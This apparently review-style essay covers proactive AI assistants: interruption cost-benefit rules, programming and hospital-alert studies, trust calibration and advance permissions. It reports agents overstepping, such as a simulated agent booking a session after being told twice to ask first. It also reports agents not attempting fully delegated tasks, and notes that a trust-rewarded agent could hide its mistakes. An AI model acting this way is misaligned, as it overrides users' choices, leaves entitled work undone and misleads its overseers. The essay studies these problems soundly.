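Suppose an alert would cost Nadia $4 if she is talking to a contractor and $1 if she is walking between buildings. If the chances are 70 and 30 per cent, the expected cost is $3.10. If Tom's invitation is worth $5 to her now and $4.50 at five o'clock, an immediate alert gains only 50 cents and isn't worth sending. If Tom has written that he will give the slot to someone else at four, the invitation will be worth nothing by five, so an immediate alert gains $5, which is more than its expected cost.

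The prices are the weak point. A microphone can pick up a conversation, but no sensor measures how much finishing it is worth to Nadia, and few people could say whether an interruption costs them $1 or $4.

Waiting often helps because an interruption can quickly become less disruptive while the message loses value slowly. In the first example, suppose that asking Nadia at five, when she is back in her car, is worth 0.78 if she wants the meeting and 0.85 if she doesn't. The delay leaves her slightly worse off if she wants the meeting, but spares her a disturbance if she doesn't. The assistant should then ask at five whenever p is between about 0.12 and 0.79, and asking immediately is never the best choice. Waiting makes it worth asking about many invitations that would not have justified a question while she was on the scaffold, and it removes most of the pressure to act without her.

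Horvitz and colleagues used a version of this called *bounded deferral*. A device waits for a good moment to deliver a message, but delivers it by a deadline even if no good moment comes. The deadline matters because help can easily become useless if it is postponed. In a scenario from Oh and colleagues, an agent offers a user who is busy debugging code a recap of the last research meeting, ten minutes before the next one starts. The offer would be worthless once the meeting had begun.

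*FLUID* (2026), which tests systems that guide people through tasks, includes timing in its scoring. Earlier tests often counted help as timely if it came within a fixed number of seconds of a reference answer. *FLUID* gives each piece of help its own window, which opens at the first sign of need and closes when the help stops being useful, and help scores higher at some moments in the window than at others. A system can also act too early. *ProActor* (2026), on agents that schedule tasks, points out that an agent acting early may lack details it needs, while one that waits for every detail is hardly proactive. None of the baseline systems in its tests fully managed both to act early and to have the necessary details.

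Research on interruption and research on agents have mostly developed separately. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a 2026 survey by An, organises the field around a simple form of Horvitz's rule, under which a system should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers worked out that cost rigorously, but their software could do little once it intervened. Agents have been capable since 2024, but their designers have reintroduced only parts of that cost, with some work penalising false alarms and other work counting mental load or computing time.

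An thinks the main obstacle now is measurement. Developers of health apps can randomise whether a prompt goes out at a given moment and then check an agreed outcome, such as how much the person walks soon afterwards. General assistance has no agreed outcome, so there is no shared standard for training an agent to choose when to act. An proposes a benchmark that includes an explicit penalty for interrupting.

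### Assistants that interrupt programmers

Much of the experimental evidence comes from programming, where the software can see what the user is working on and log every response.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students two 20-minute coding sessions, one with an ordinary chat assistant and one with an assistant that also made suggestions unasked. The students got 12 to 18 per cent more done with the proactive assistant, depending on the version, as measured by the tests their code passed. Some of this gain may have come from the proactive assistant's ability to see the student's code, which the ordinary one lacked, rather than from its initiative.

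Lab studies also suggest how disruptive unrequested help can be. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 participants write three programs, each with a different version of an AI partner. Of the 398 times the two proactive versions stepped in, participants took up the help 53 per cent of the time and ignored or missed it 35 per cent of the time. The other 12 per cent were disruptions, in which people stopped to look, found nothing useful and dismissed or reversed what the AI had done. On a seven-point scale for disruption, participants rated the version that waited for prompts at 1.6 and the plainer proactive version at 4.6. The other proactive version, which showed the AI's cursor moving through the code, scored 3.8, but with so few participants the difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance.

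Both experiments used set tasks and lasted an hour or two at most. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, took the question into ordinary work. For five days, 15 professional developers used a code editor made by JetBrains with an assistant that offered, unasked, to improve their code. It made 229 offers, at three kinds of moment:

| When the assistant stepped in | Offers | Developers who opened the suggestion |
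|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved a finished set of changes) | 155 | 52% |
| After the developer typed an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62 per cent of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one said the offers felt "like advertisement". Someone who has just rejected an AI's work may well need help, but probably doesn't want more help from the same AI. After a commit, a developer has finished one task and not yet started another, so an interruption disrupts little. Pu and colleagues likewise found that stepping in between tasks worked best overall.

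Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the chat, compared with 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Pu and colleagues saw a similar gap in the lab, about 19 seconds compared with 35. Unasked help may be quicker to deal with because it concerns what is already on the screen. But the developers in the field study opened only the offers that appealed to them, and people may save their harder questions for chats they start themselves. The number of machines with active users fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, so the later results come mostly from people who didn't mind the feature.

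### When the estimate of p is wrong

Horvitz's arithmetic depends on p, and the signals used to estimate it are often ambiguous. Chen and colleagues' assistant treated five seconds without typing as a sign that the student was planning and might welcome ideas. Pu and colleagues' system also treated inactivity as a good time to step in, but their participants said that when they stopped typing they were usually thinking hard and wanted to be left alone until they were stuck. The same system treated comments in the code as requests. This often worked, but one participant said that comments were "helpful little notes for myself".

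*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) measures how well language models identify when to offer help. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of computer use by volunteers, mostly students, and divided it into 28,528 events. In about a quarter of these, the user had turned to an AI system for help. A model is given the previous five minutes of activity and has to predict whether the user turned to AI at that point.

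Without extra training, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64 per cent of the time in a test where guessing would score about 50 per cent. It recognised 81 per cent of the moments when the user wanted help, but only 61 per cent of its interventions came at the right time. Most of the other models intervened even more often. GPT-4o-mini caught 96 per cent of the moments of need, mainly by stepping in almost every time. If an intervention by DeepSeek-V3.2 is right 61 per cent of the time, p is 0.61, which on Nadia's numbers is high enough to justify a question but not an acceptance.

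The share of interventions that are welcome could be lower in real use. About half the moments in the test called for help, and the published scores imply that the best model also stepped in at roughly half of those that didn't. If it made errors at the same rate across the whole recording, where only a quarter of events involved an AI system, about one intervention in three would be welcome, which is barely enough to justify even asking a question. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Tang and colleagues deliberately chose moments without need that looked like moments with it, and many moments in real use would be easier to tell apart.

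A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 57 to 74 per cent after training on 741 real examples, but only to 62 per cent after training on the same number written by an AI. Real users ask for help in bursts with long gaps between them, and the artificial data lacked this pattern. The models are some way behind the best ones available now, which may do better.

The benchmark counts a moment as one of need if the user went to an AI system. But someone who was about to ask a question may not want a machine to raise it first, and someone who never thought of asking might have been glad of the help. More capable models won't fix this problem with the label, because a system can predict requests very well and still be wrong about when unrequested help is welcome.

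The assistant's estimate of p can also be wrong. Nadia's calendar is free at three, so the assistant might put p at 0.95. But if she leaves so much out of her calendar that she wants only 70 per cent of such meetings, accepting is worth 0.7 on average and asking is worth 0.77, a difference of only 0.07. With the non-refundable room, asking is still worth 0.77 but accepting is worth only 0.4. Errors in p do the most damage when a wrong act has serious consequences, which is a reason for the system to ask before such acts even when its estimate of p is very high.

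### Costs that add up

A system that applies the rule to one message at a time can approve every interruption and still interrupt far too often. Chen and colleagues tested this almost directly. When one version of their assistant waited at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions and showed three at a time, 90 per cent of the students who used it preferred it to ordinary chat. When another version waited only 5 seconds and showed five, its users still got about 12 per cent more done than with ordinary chat, but only 47 per cent preferred it.

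Hospital record systems warn doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses as they prescribe. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians in different health systems overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87 per cent. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by three quarters.

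A doctor may read a warning about a painkiller and prescribe the drug anyway because the patient has taken it safely for years, so an override doesn't always mean that the alert was useless or ignored. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests that such repeat prescriptions may be one reason clinicians became more likely to override with each additional alert. It proposes letting clinicians "snooze" an alert for a year.

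The greater danger is that people stop reading the alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. The evidence that the number of alerts causes this is weaker than the override rates suggest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overriding than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses reported on themselves, at a single point in time, and wards with more alerts may also have been busier.

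Under the rule, each alert lowers the value of the next one. If Nadia gets so many questions that she dismisses them unread, asking about a meeting she wants is worth no more than the 0.4 for staying silent. Asking about one she doesn't want is worth 0.7, still less than the 0.9 for silence. Asking is then never the best option, however well the assistant estimates p. The designer can fix this by lowering the value of each interruption to reflect the attention it takes from later ones, or by limiting the number of interruptions per day. Horvitz's rule allows for this lost attention, but the designer has to include it explicitly because it doesn't show up in any single message.

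Hospitals usually try to solve the problem by ranking alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* evaluates one such system at a specialist hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 per cent, and reminders stopped 1 per cent. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the forcefulness of the alerts doesn't fully explain the gap. Still, more than 52,000 reminders led to changes in 517 prescriptions.

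### Costs that fall on someone else

Horvitz's rule weighs an act's value to the user and includes Tom only as part of the evidence. If a wrong acceptance harms Nadia little but wastes Tom's afternoon, the assistant will accept too readily, and her responses won't correct this. Counting Tom's loss as 1 would lower the value of a wrong acceptance from 0 to −1, as the non-refundable room did, and raise the threshold to 0.89. A provider could also lower the thresholds by counting its own gain from contact with the user as a benefit.

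In a group, even a question disturbs other people. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which tests the timing of AI contributions to group chats, points out that an interruption takes the attention of several participants at once. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that can raise a hand and wait for permission to speak. Participants rated the agent 4.57 for not interrupting others when it raised a hand, compared with 3.83 when it didn't. However, they always tried the hand-raising version second, so they may have got used to the agent.

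The most serious evidence about harm to others comes from a hospital trial. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, often has no symptoms, and doctors often miss it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert for the condition in a trial of 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. For a random half of the patients, the alert appeared whenever a clinician who could place orders opened the patient's record. For the others, the system logged the alert but didn't show it.

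Within two weeks, 21.3 per cent of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or got worse, against 20.9 per cent of patients given usual care, which is no real difference. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 per cent of patients in the alert group died, against 8.6 per cent with usual care. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The two non-teaching hospitals had just 765 patients, so chance could explain part of the difference.

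Nobody knows how a pop-up could have caused those deaths. Clinicians who saw it ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often, but the changes in care that the researchers measured didn't seem to account for the harm. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson wondered about excess fluids and distraction, but said there was no "one clear culprit". The alerts interrupted clinicians, but any resulting harm fell on patients, who hadn't agreed to this. The researchers didn't have to ask for their consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

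The trial also shows that the benefit in the rule can be small even when p is high. The alert appeared only when blood tests met the standard definition of kidney injury, so p was close to 1, but the doctors lacked a treatment that reliably helped.

Later trials tested alerts that gave doctors something more useful to do. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) pointed doctors to drugs that might be harming the kidneys. Among 5,060 patients, doctors stopped such drugs in 61.1 per cent of cases with the alert and 55.9 per cent without. In the alert group, 23.1 per cent of patients died, needed dialysis or got worse, against 25.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024)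 combined an alert with a set of recommended steps for 2,208 patients, which changed their care but not their outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, although fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse.

In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) intervened even earlier. They used a machine-learning risk score to pick out 180 patients who had not yet failed any kidney test, and sent a kidney specialist to advise the doctors of a random half. The visits made no difference to the patients' kidney function, and doctors followed this early advice less often than advice given in the usual way. An accurate prediction is of little use if nobody acts on it or if acting on it doesn't help. In Horvitz's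 formula, as the benefit B shrinks towards zero, the threshold C/(B + C) rises towards 1, until no degree of certainty about the need justifies the interruption.

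## What trust in such a system is, and what builds or breaks it

Nadia's assistant could apply Horvitz's rule perfectly and still be of little use to her. If she distrusts it, she will dismiss its questions and redo its bookings by hand. If she trusts it too much, she won't notice a booking mistake until Tom is already waiting, because she won't have checked her calendar.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

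Much of the research on trust in machines starts from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Nadia is uncertain because she can't foresee how the assistant will interpret an email, and she is vulnerable because an acceptance sent to Tom in her name commits her.

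Trust in this sense is Nadia's state of mind. *Reliance* is what she does, such as leaving the assistant's bookings unchecked. *Trustworthiness* is how far the assistant deserves her trust. Any of these can be present without the others. Nadia may distrust an assistant but rely on it because her firm requires her to, or trust one but hardly use it because she likes writing to clients herself.

Questionnaires measure users' trust in a system and logs of accepted suggestions measure their reliance on it, but neither shows whether that trust or reliance was justified. *Proactive Computing* (2026) cites a review of 116 ways of measuring trust in automation, including questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signs, so two studies of "trust" may have measured different things. Several experiments on proactive systems use a scale by Madsen and Gregor (2000), which divides trust in a computer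 into five parts. Three are judgements that the system is understandable, competent and reliable. The other two are personal attachment to it and faith that it will cope with new situations. Zargham and colleagues object that such scales were made for software that waits for commands. They think trust in a proactive system may also depend on whether users are comfortable letting it take the initiative.

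### Too much trust and too little

*Calibrated trust* in a system matches the system's performance. *Overtrust* is more trust than the performance warrants, and *undertrust* is less. Undertrust can make people give up a useful machine. *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of fire detectors, which people may stop using after too many false alarms, despite the danger. Overtrust leads people to use a system for things it does badly, or to stop checking it.

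A user whose trust matches a system's average performance can still rely on it in the wrong cases. Suppose the assistant is right about 95 per cent of invitations from colleagues and 70 per cent of those from clients, and that colleagues send 60 of every 100. It is then right 85 per cent of the time overall. If Nadia trusts it that much for every invitation, she will let it accept them all, because on the earlier figures accepting is better than asking when the assistant is more than 78 per cent likely to be right. But she would do better to have it ask her about invitations from clients. Her trust lacks what Lee and See called *specificity*, which means that trust attaches to particular functions of a system and not just to the system as a whole.

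Nadia has lopsided evidence for deciding how much to trust the assistant. Tom will phone if it wrongly accepts an invitation, but she may never hear about an invitation it ignored.

### Leaving something to another's discretion

Lee and See's definition of trust applies to a lift as well as to a secretary. The philosopher Annette Baier gave a narrower account in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which trusting someone means leaving something one cares about in their keeping, with some discretion over how they look after it. This discretion makes the arrangement useful, since nobody has to write instructions for every case, but it also makes it dangerous.

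Baier saw that goodwill is not enough to make someone trustworthy. She imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may mean well and paint well, but the parents had handed over only the care of their child.

Nadia's assistant could overstep in the same way. Even if it predicted with 99 per cent accuracy which meetings she wants, it would be wrong to promise her time to clients if she had only meant it to keep her calendar tidy. Without a request that shows what she is delegating, the assistant has to work out the limits of its role as well as the task. Its accuracy in predicting meetings doesn't show how well it judges those limits, so she needs another reason to trust it.

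### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Baier's account also supports an argument that Nadia can't trust the assistant at all. Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, to separate trust from mere reliance. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed his neighbours but not betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his goodwill towards them. On this argument, software has no goodwill to count on. Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI lacks the emotions and the responsibility for its actions that trust requires, and that what people call trust in AI is really reliance.

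C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) offers a good reply, which is that people also trust things that have no will. A climber trusts a rope by no longer asking whether it will hold, and can feel something like betrayal if it snaps. Nadia takes the same attitude to her assistant when she stops opening the calendar to check. Another reply is that she needs goodwill from the people at the provider, who decide what the assistant looks for and whose interests it takes into account.

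The objection does show that Nadia would be wrong to expect loyalty from the software. But whether or not the assistant cares about her, she still has to decide whether to give it discretion, which means letting it make choices within limits that nobody wrote down. "Trust" is a reasonable word for her willingness to do that, and the experiments measure roughly this willingness.

### How far an assistant should go

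Kraus and colleagues, working mainly at Ulm University in Germany, compared four levels of proactive dialogue:

| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| None | Waits until the person asks for help |
| Notification | Mentions that it has a suggestion, which the person can ask to hear or ignore |
| Suggestion | Recommends an option, gives a reason, and asks the person to accept or decline |
| Intervention | Chooses the option itself, gives a reason, and moves on |

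The 42 participants, mostly students, used a laptop to plan two do-it-yourself projects, a wooden nesting box and a copper-tube candle holder. A small humanoid robot sat beside the screen. Each project had five steps, and at each step the participant chose among four tools or methods. Each choice earned up to 30 points, which appeared on the screen immediately. Each participant met the robot at only one of the four levels, and it favoured the best option at every level.

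Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants rated the notifying robot above the intervening one on competence and reliability, two of Madsen and Gregor's five parts of trust. For the nesting box, which they found easier, they also rated the notifying robot above the one that waited. For the candle holder, they rated the waiting robot about as highly as the notifying one, perhaps because they needed its help enough to ask for it.

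Oddly, the intervening robot did badly on competence, even though it picked the best option every time it stepped in and the points on the screen confirmed this. Participants seem to have marked it down for taking over, even on a question meant to be about ability. The finding is far from secure, because each group had only 10 or 11 people and the researchers made many comparisons. The notifying robot also had the longest conversations with participants, who may simply have liked talking to it.

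Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue*, then asked whether the right level of proactivity depends on the situation. They showed 163 people first-person videos of a household robot called Kurt and let them choose how to respond. In one scene, the viewer comes home with groceries. In another, the phone rings and the viewer leaves a half-read newspaper on the table. Four groups saw the robot use the same level throughout. For a fifth group, the researchers chose the level by hand to suit each scene, so the robot offered to put the groceries away, left the newspaper alone, and threw out an empty bottle without asking.

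The researchers concluded that adapting to the situation increases trust, but their results support this only weakly. Although the five groups differed overall, no two groups differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The adaptive robot also leads only after the researchers subtract each person's starting trust score, and its group happened to start out the least trusting. Without that subtraction, the robot that always made suggestions scores slightly higher, at about 5.4 out of 7 against 5.3 for the adaptive one. The intervening robot comes last either way, at about 4.8 before the subtraction.

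The researchers had expected people to want the newspaper left where it was, but 65 per cent of those whose robot waited to be asked requested its help. Only 23 per cent accepted when the robot suggested helping, and only 20 per cent went along with it when it started by itself. People were apparently more willing to accept the same help when it was their own idea.

An assistant can sometimes earn more trust by taking initiative. *Was that successful?* (Kraus, Schiller and colleagues, 2020) found that a proactive do-it-yourself assistant built more trust than a purely reactive one. In the nesting-box task, too, the robot that waited to be asked was not the favourite. Together, these studies favour an assistant that shows it has something to offer and leaves the decision to the person.

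### Testing agents over a simulated week

Kraus and colleagues' robots helped with one small task at a time. A personal agent handles many tasks, some of them competing, over many days, for a user who wants different things done in different ways. Oh and colleagues argue that its designers should pursue three objectives together. *Task capability* is the ability to anticipate what the user needs and do useful work correctly. *Temporal allocation* is scheduling computing work according to what resources are free and when the user needs the results. *Trust* is how confident users are in the agent and how willing they are to rely on it.

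They combine the three in a formula. A designer should choose the agent A with the highest value of

λ₁ × capability(A) + λ₂ × timing(A) + λ₃ × trust(A)

where the weights λ are positive and add up to 1. With a weighted sum, enough extra capability can always make up for a loss of trust. Whether users would agree to that exchange is something the formula can't settle, because the answer is hidden in the weights.

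Proactivity-Gym tests current agents in ten simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days each. In one, Jordan asks whether a certain monitor really costs £150. A good agent should notice that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable and that the shop's stock will be worth checking on Tuesday. What the agent may do next depends on which of three simulated users it is working for. The "Reviewer" wants to give approval before the agent even saves a plan, the "Planner" lets it save the plan but not make the purchase, and the "Operator" lets it spend the £160 without asking.

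The researchers tested nine models inside three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Not every model ran in every harness, so there were 23 combinations, and each went through 90 runs. These are the averages for four of the models:

| Model | Task capability (0–100) | Put the urgent task first and openly deferred the other | Went as far as the user wanted | Trust, as rated by AI judges (1–5) |
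|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 21 | 0% | 42% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 6% | 47% | 3.5 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 54 | 18% | 51% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 52% | 52% | 4.3 |

Task capability triples from the weakest of these models to the strongest, but the match with the user's preferred depth improves by only ten percentage points. These tests were run with the models' reasoning switched off. When reasoning was set to maximum for GPT 5.6 Sol in one harness, its capability rose from 50 to 59, but its match with the user's preference rose only from 51 to 54 per cent. Judging how far to go seems to be a separate skill that doesn't automatically improve with capability.

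In many of the failures, the agent did not act. When the user had fully delegated a task, the agents made no valid attempt at it 77 per cent of the time, and even Claude Opus 5 made none 46 per cent of the time.

The timing scores understate how often agents chose the urgent task, because an agent earned credit only if it also stated that the other task would wait. Across all combinations, agents chose the urgent task 44 per cent of the time but explicitly deferred the other only 11 per cent of the time. Some may have had the right priorities without stating them. That is still a fault, because a user can't tell whether an agent that silently postpones a job has forgotten it.

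The last column comes from two language models that read the logs and rated the agents on Madsen and Gregor's five parts of trust. Their ratings correlated strongly with task capability (0.70, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with whether the agent went as far as the user wanted (0.23). A developer who used such judges instead of people could therefore see high trust scores for a very capable agent that keeps overstepping.

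### What thirty people made of it

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people (24 students and six professionals) to read 14 scenarios and imagine themselves as the user. Four of the scenarios were logs of a simulated week with an agent. The agent's work in these logs was always correct, and only its depth of intervention varied.

In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2 the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On Day 3 the user repeats the instruction. On Day 4 the agent adds a session and a reminder in a free evening slot and reports this afterwards. This is a small version of Baier's purple nursery, since the work is fine but the agent made a decision that belonged to the user.

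Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in each week. When an agent that had respected the user's preference stopped doing so, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points. When an agent went back to respecting it, trust rose by 1.27. In the log where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of the final act at 4.71.

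Continuing to distrust an assistant after a single lapse is sound inference, though it can also look like a grudge. Suppose Nadia thinks her assistant either always asks before writing to a client or asks four times out of five. A single unapproved message rules out the first possibility, and however often the assistant asks after that, it stays ruled out unless someone has changed the software. One participant reasoned similarly, writing that there was no guarantee the agent would not repeat its earlier behaviour.

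Trust may fall less in Nadia's case, because people might forgive her assistant's mistake more readily. The agent in the log broke an instruction the user had given twice, whereas Nadia's assistant misjudged a wish she had never expressed.

Most participants would put up with an agent that asked unnecessarily if its work was better, but not with one that acted when it should have asked. They chose between an agent that did complete work but ignored how involved the user wanted to be, and one that respected this preference but left out a detail, such as the translation of one phrase. When the user wanted to approve things first, participants chose the respectful but incomplete agent in 68 per cent of comparisons. When the user had delegated the task entirely, they chose it in only 15 per cent. Their tolerance for unnecessary requests had limits, and one participant stopped trusting an agent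 that asked for approval twice more after the user told it not to.

The most dramatic figures concern timing. Participants would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing only 26.7 per cent of the time, but would accept help prepared while they slept 97.8 per cent of the time, even if they had to correct it in the morning. The comparison was heavily weighted against immediate help, however. In one scenario, the user is finishing a job application due that night and has ten points of AI allowance left, of which the application needs eight. The agent offers to spend six points on a write-up for the next application. Almost anyone would refuse that offer, so the refusal shows little about interruptions in general.

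In a fairer test without this conflict, immediate help required only ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline. Participants still preferred the overnight version 64 per cent of the time. One participant had a good reason to disagree, because nobody can correct an agent during the night if it starts in the wrong direction.

The sample was only thirty people, all of whom already knew language models well. More importantly, they only read about these weeks, in a questionnaire that took about an hour, so the agent's appointments, good or bad, never affected their own evenings. They were also reminded of their earlier trust rating before giving a new one, which may have made them think in terms of rises and falls. They do seem to have judged from the imaginary user's point of view, as instructed. When the quality of the work was equal, they preferred the agent that respected the user's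 preference in 86 per cent of cases where they shared that preference and 91 per cent where they didn't.

### Help that makes people feel less capable

People sometimes turn down good help from a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. An unrequested offer can suggest that they aren't coping. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort *self-threat* and have studied it among colleagues for years.

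Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, which they either had or hadn't requested. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". When the help came from Taylor, the average threat rating was 1.83 if the worker had asked and 2.83 if not. With ChatGPT it was 2.37 and 2.70. Unrequested help was more threatening from either source, but the lack of a request made three times as much difference when the helper was a person. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT mainly because workers found its help more threatening than Taylor's even when they had asked for it.

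In a second experiment, with 571 workers, an AI add-on for PowerPoint either offered to draft some ideas or presented a draft it had already made. Both were more threatening than help the worker had asked for, and they did not differ significantly from each other. If that is right, an assistant that only *suggests* protects a user's control but not their self-esteem.

*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect among 92 people who imagined writing code with an AI partner. On a seven-point scale of feeling less competent, those who got unrequested help scored 4.21, against 3.45 for those who had asked for it. They were also less satisfied with the system (3.14 against 4.23). The effect on feelings of competence was stronger among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI.

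The wording of the story may explain part of this. The proactive assistant began by saying that the programmer was taking longer than usual, and it said the programmer would not be able to review its code. In the other version, the programmer noticed the delay and chose to skip the review. So the versions differed in how tactful the assistant was and whether the programmer chose to skip the review, as well as in whether the help was requested. Without the remark about slowness, people might have felt less discomfort.

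The threat also depends on how competent the helper is and what it helps with. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023), an experiment with 199 software developers, found that unrequested help caused self-threat only if the agent was more competent than the developer. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, an experiment with 135 people, found that threat increased more when the task mattered to a person's identity. Nadia probably doesn't see keeping a calendar as part of her identity, so an unrequested booking might not bother her. An unrequested redesign of her floor plan would bother her more, and she might feel worse the better the redesign was.

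All four papers rely largely on imagined episodes, and nobody knows whether the discomfort lasts once people are used to a system. If it does last, it will cause undertrust that greater accuracy won't fix. Harari and Amir found that people who felt more threatened also expected the tool to improve their work less, although the story gave them no reason to doubt the tool's ability.

### What designers can do, and whether it calibrates trust

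The best-supported way to maintain trust is to match how much the system does on its own to what the user wants for each kind of task. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study noticed mismatches even when the work was perfect, and their trust did not fully recover. Nadia's assistant could ask her once whether it may answer clients, then follow her answer. The agents in Proactivity-Gym often failed to do this even when the user had stated a policy, so it is safer to enforce the answer with permissions in the harness than to rely on the model.

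Starting with little initiative and adding more is also sensible, but the direct evidence is thinner. Zargham and colleagues state that users typically want low levels of proactivity at first, which can increase as they get to know a system, and cite a 2008 study of adaptive agents. None of the newer experiments followed people long enough to observe this. In the household robot study, trust in the version that intervened rose between the two measurements. But the first measurement came just after the robot had cleared away an unfinished newspaper, and the second after it had thrown out an empty bottle, so trust may have risen because people preferred the second task, not because they had grown more comfortable with the robot.

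A better argument for starting low is that acting without approval damages trust more than asking needlessly does, and one good act doesn't repair the damage. An agent that knows little about its user should therefore err towards asking. But it must also be able to stop asking, since the agents in Proactivity-Gym were already too cautious with users who had delegated the work.

*Proactive Computing* recommends that systems explain their behaviour, estimate their own uncertainty and avoid risky acts when confidence is low. The experiments can't show how much explanations help. In the do-it-yourself study, the intervening robot gave a reason for every choice and still did worst, but the study had no version without reasons for comparison. What an explanation says probably matters more than whether one is given. "I accepted because this meeting looks important" would reassure Nadia without telling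 her anything she could check. "I'd like to accept because your calendar is empty at three" would remind her that she has the school run then.

The second explanation helps calibrate her trust because it shows her the limits of the assistant's information, while the first only raises her trust. Most of the experiments can't separate these effects because they never varied how good the system was. The do-it-yourself robot always favoured the best option, and the agents in the week-long logs always did the work correctly. When a system is always right, any design that increases trust looks like an improvement. To find out whether a design calibrates trust, researchers would have to give some people a good agent and others a bad one, and see whether the design widened the difference in trust between the two groups.

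Matching depth to preference passes at least part of that test. An agent that ignores its user's instructions is less trustworthy, so the fall in trust in Oh and colleagues' study was a justified correction. Starting low can help too, because Nadia sees what the assistant would have done before it has the power to do it. If it proposes twenty acceptances and she would have refused six, she learns from answering twenty questions that it is right about 70 per cent of the time. But a low start calibrates her trust only if she reads the proposals. If she taps "yes" to all of them from the scaffold, the assistant will have a perfect record even if some of its proposals were wrong.

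Developers can also train an agent to gain its user's trust. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent whose training reward combines task performance with an estimate of the user's trust. This could teach an agent not to interrupt when it isn't welcome, but an agent can also earn such a reward by proposing only what its user is sure to approve, or by not mentioning its mistakes. The task reward guards against this only as far as it detects bad work that the user hasn't noticed.

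## What a permission given in advance covers

The trust experiments favour an assistant that asks its user once how far it may go and then keeps to the answer. But that answer has to cover situations the user hasn't thought about. If Nadia ticks a box marked "always allow replies to invitations", it isn't obvious that she has agreed to let the assistant accept Tom's invitation for Thursday afternoon.

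### Four grounds for sending the same email

The assistant could accept Tom's invitation because Nadia asked it to, because she approved that one act, because she gave a *standing permission* (consent given once that covers later acts without individual approval), or because it presumed she would agree.

| Ground | In Nadia's case | What she knows when she consents | What she leaves to the assistant |
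|---|---|---|---|
| Request | She types "accept Tom's meeting" | The act, and her reasons for it | The wording |
| Approval of one act | She taps "yes" under a draft reply | The act, as far as the draft shows it | Noticing the email, and choosing what to propose and what to show her |
| Standing permission | She once ticked "always allow" | A description of a class of acts | Which acts to carry out, when, and for whom |
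| Presumed consent | The assistant infers that she would agree | Nothing, since she hasn't consented | Everything, including whether she would object |

Nadia is better prepared when she requests an email than when she approves one, even if the email is the same. When she makes a request, she has already thought about Thursday and may have remembered the school run. When she approves a draft from a scaffold, she may consider only what the assistant shows her.

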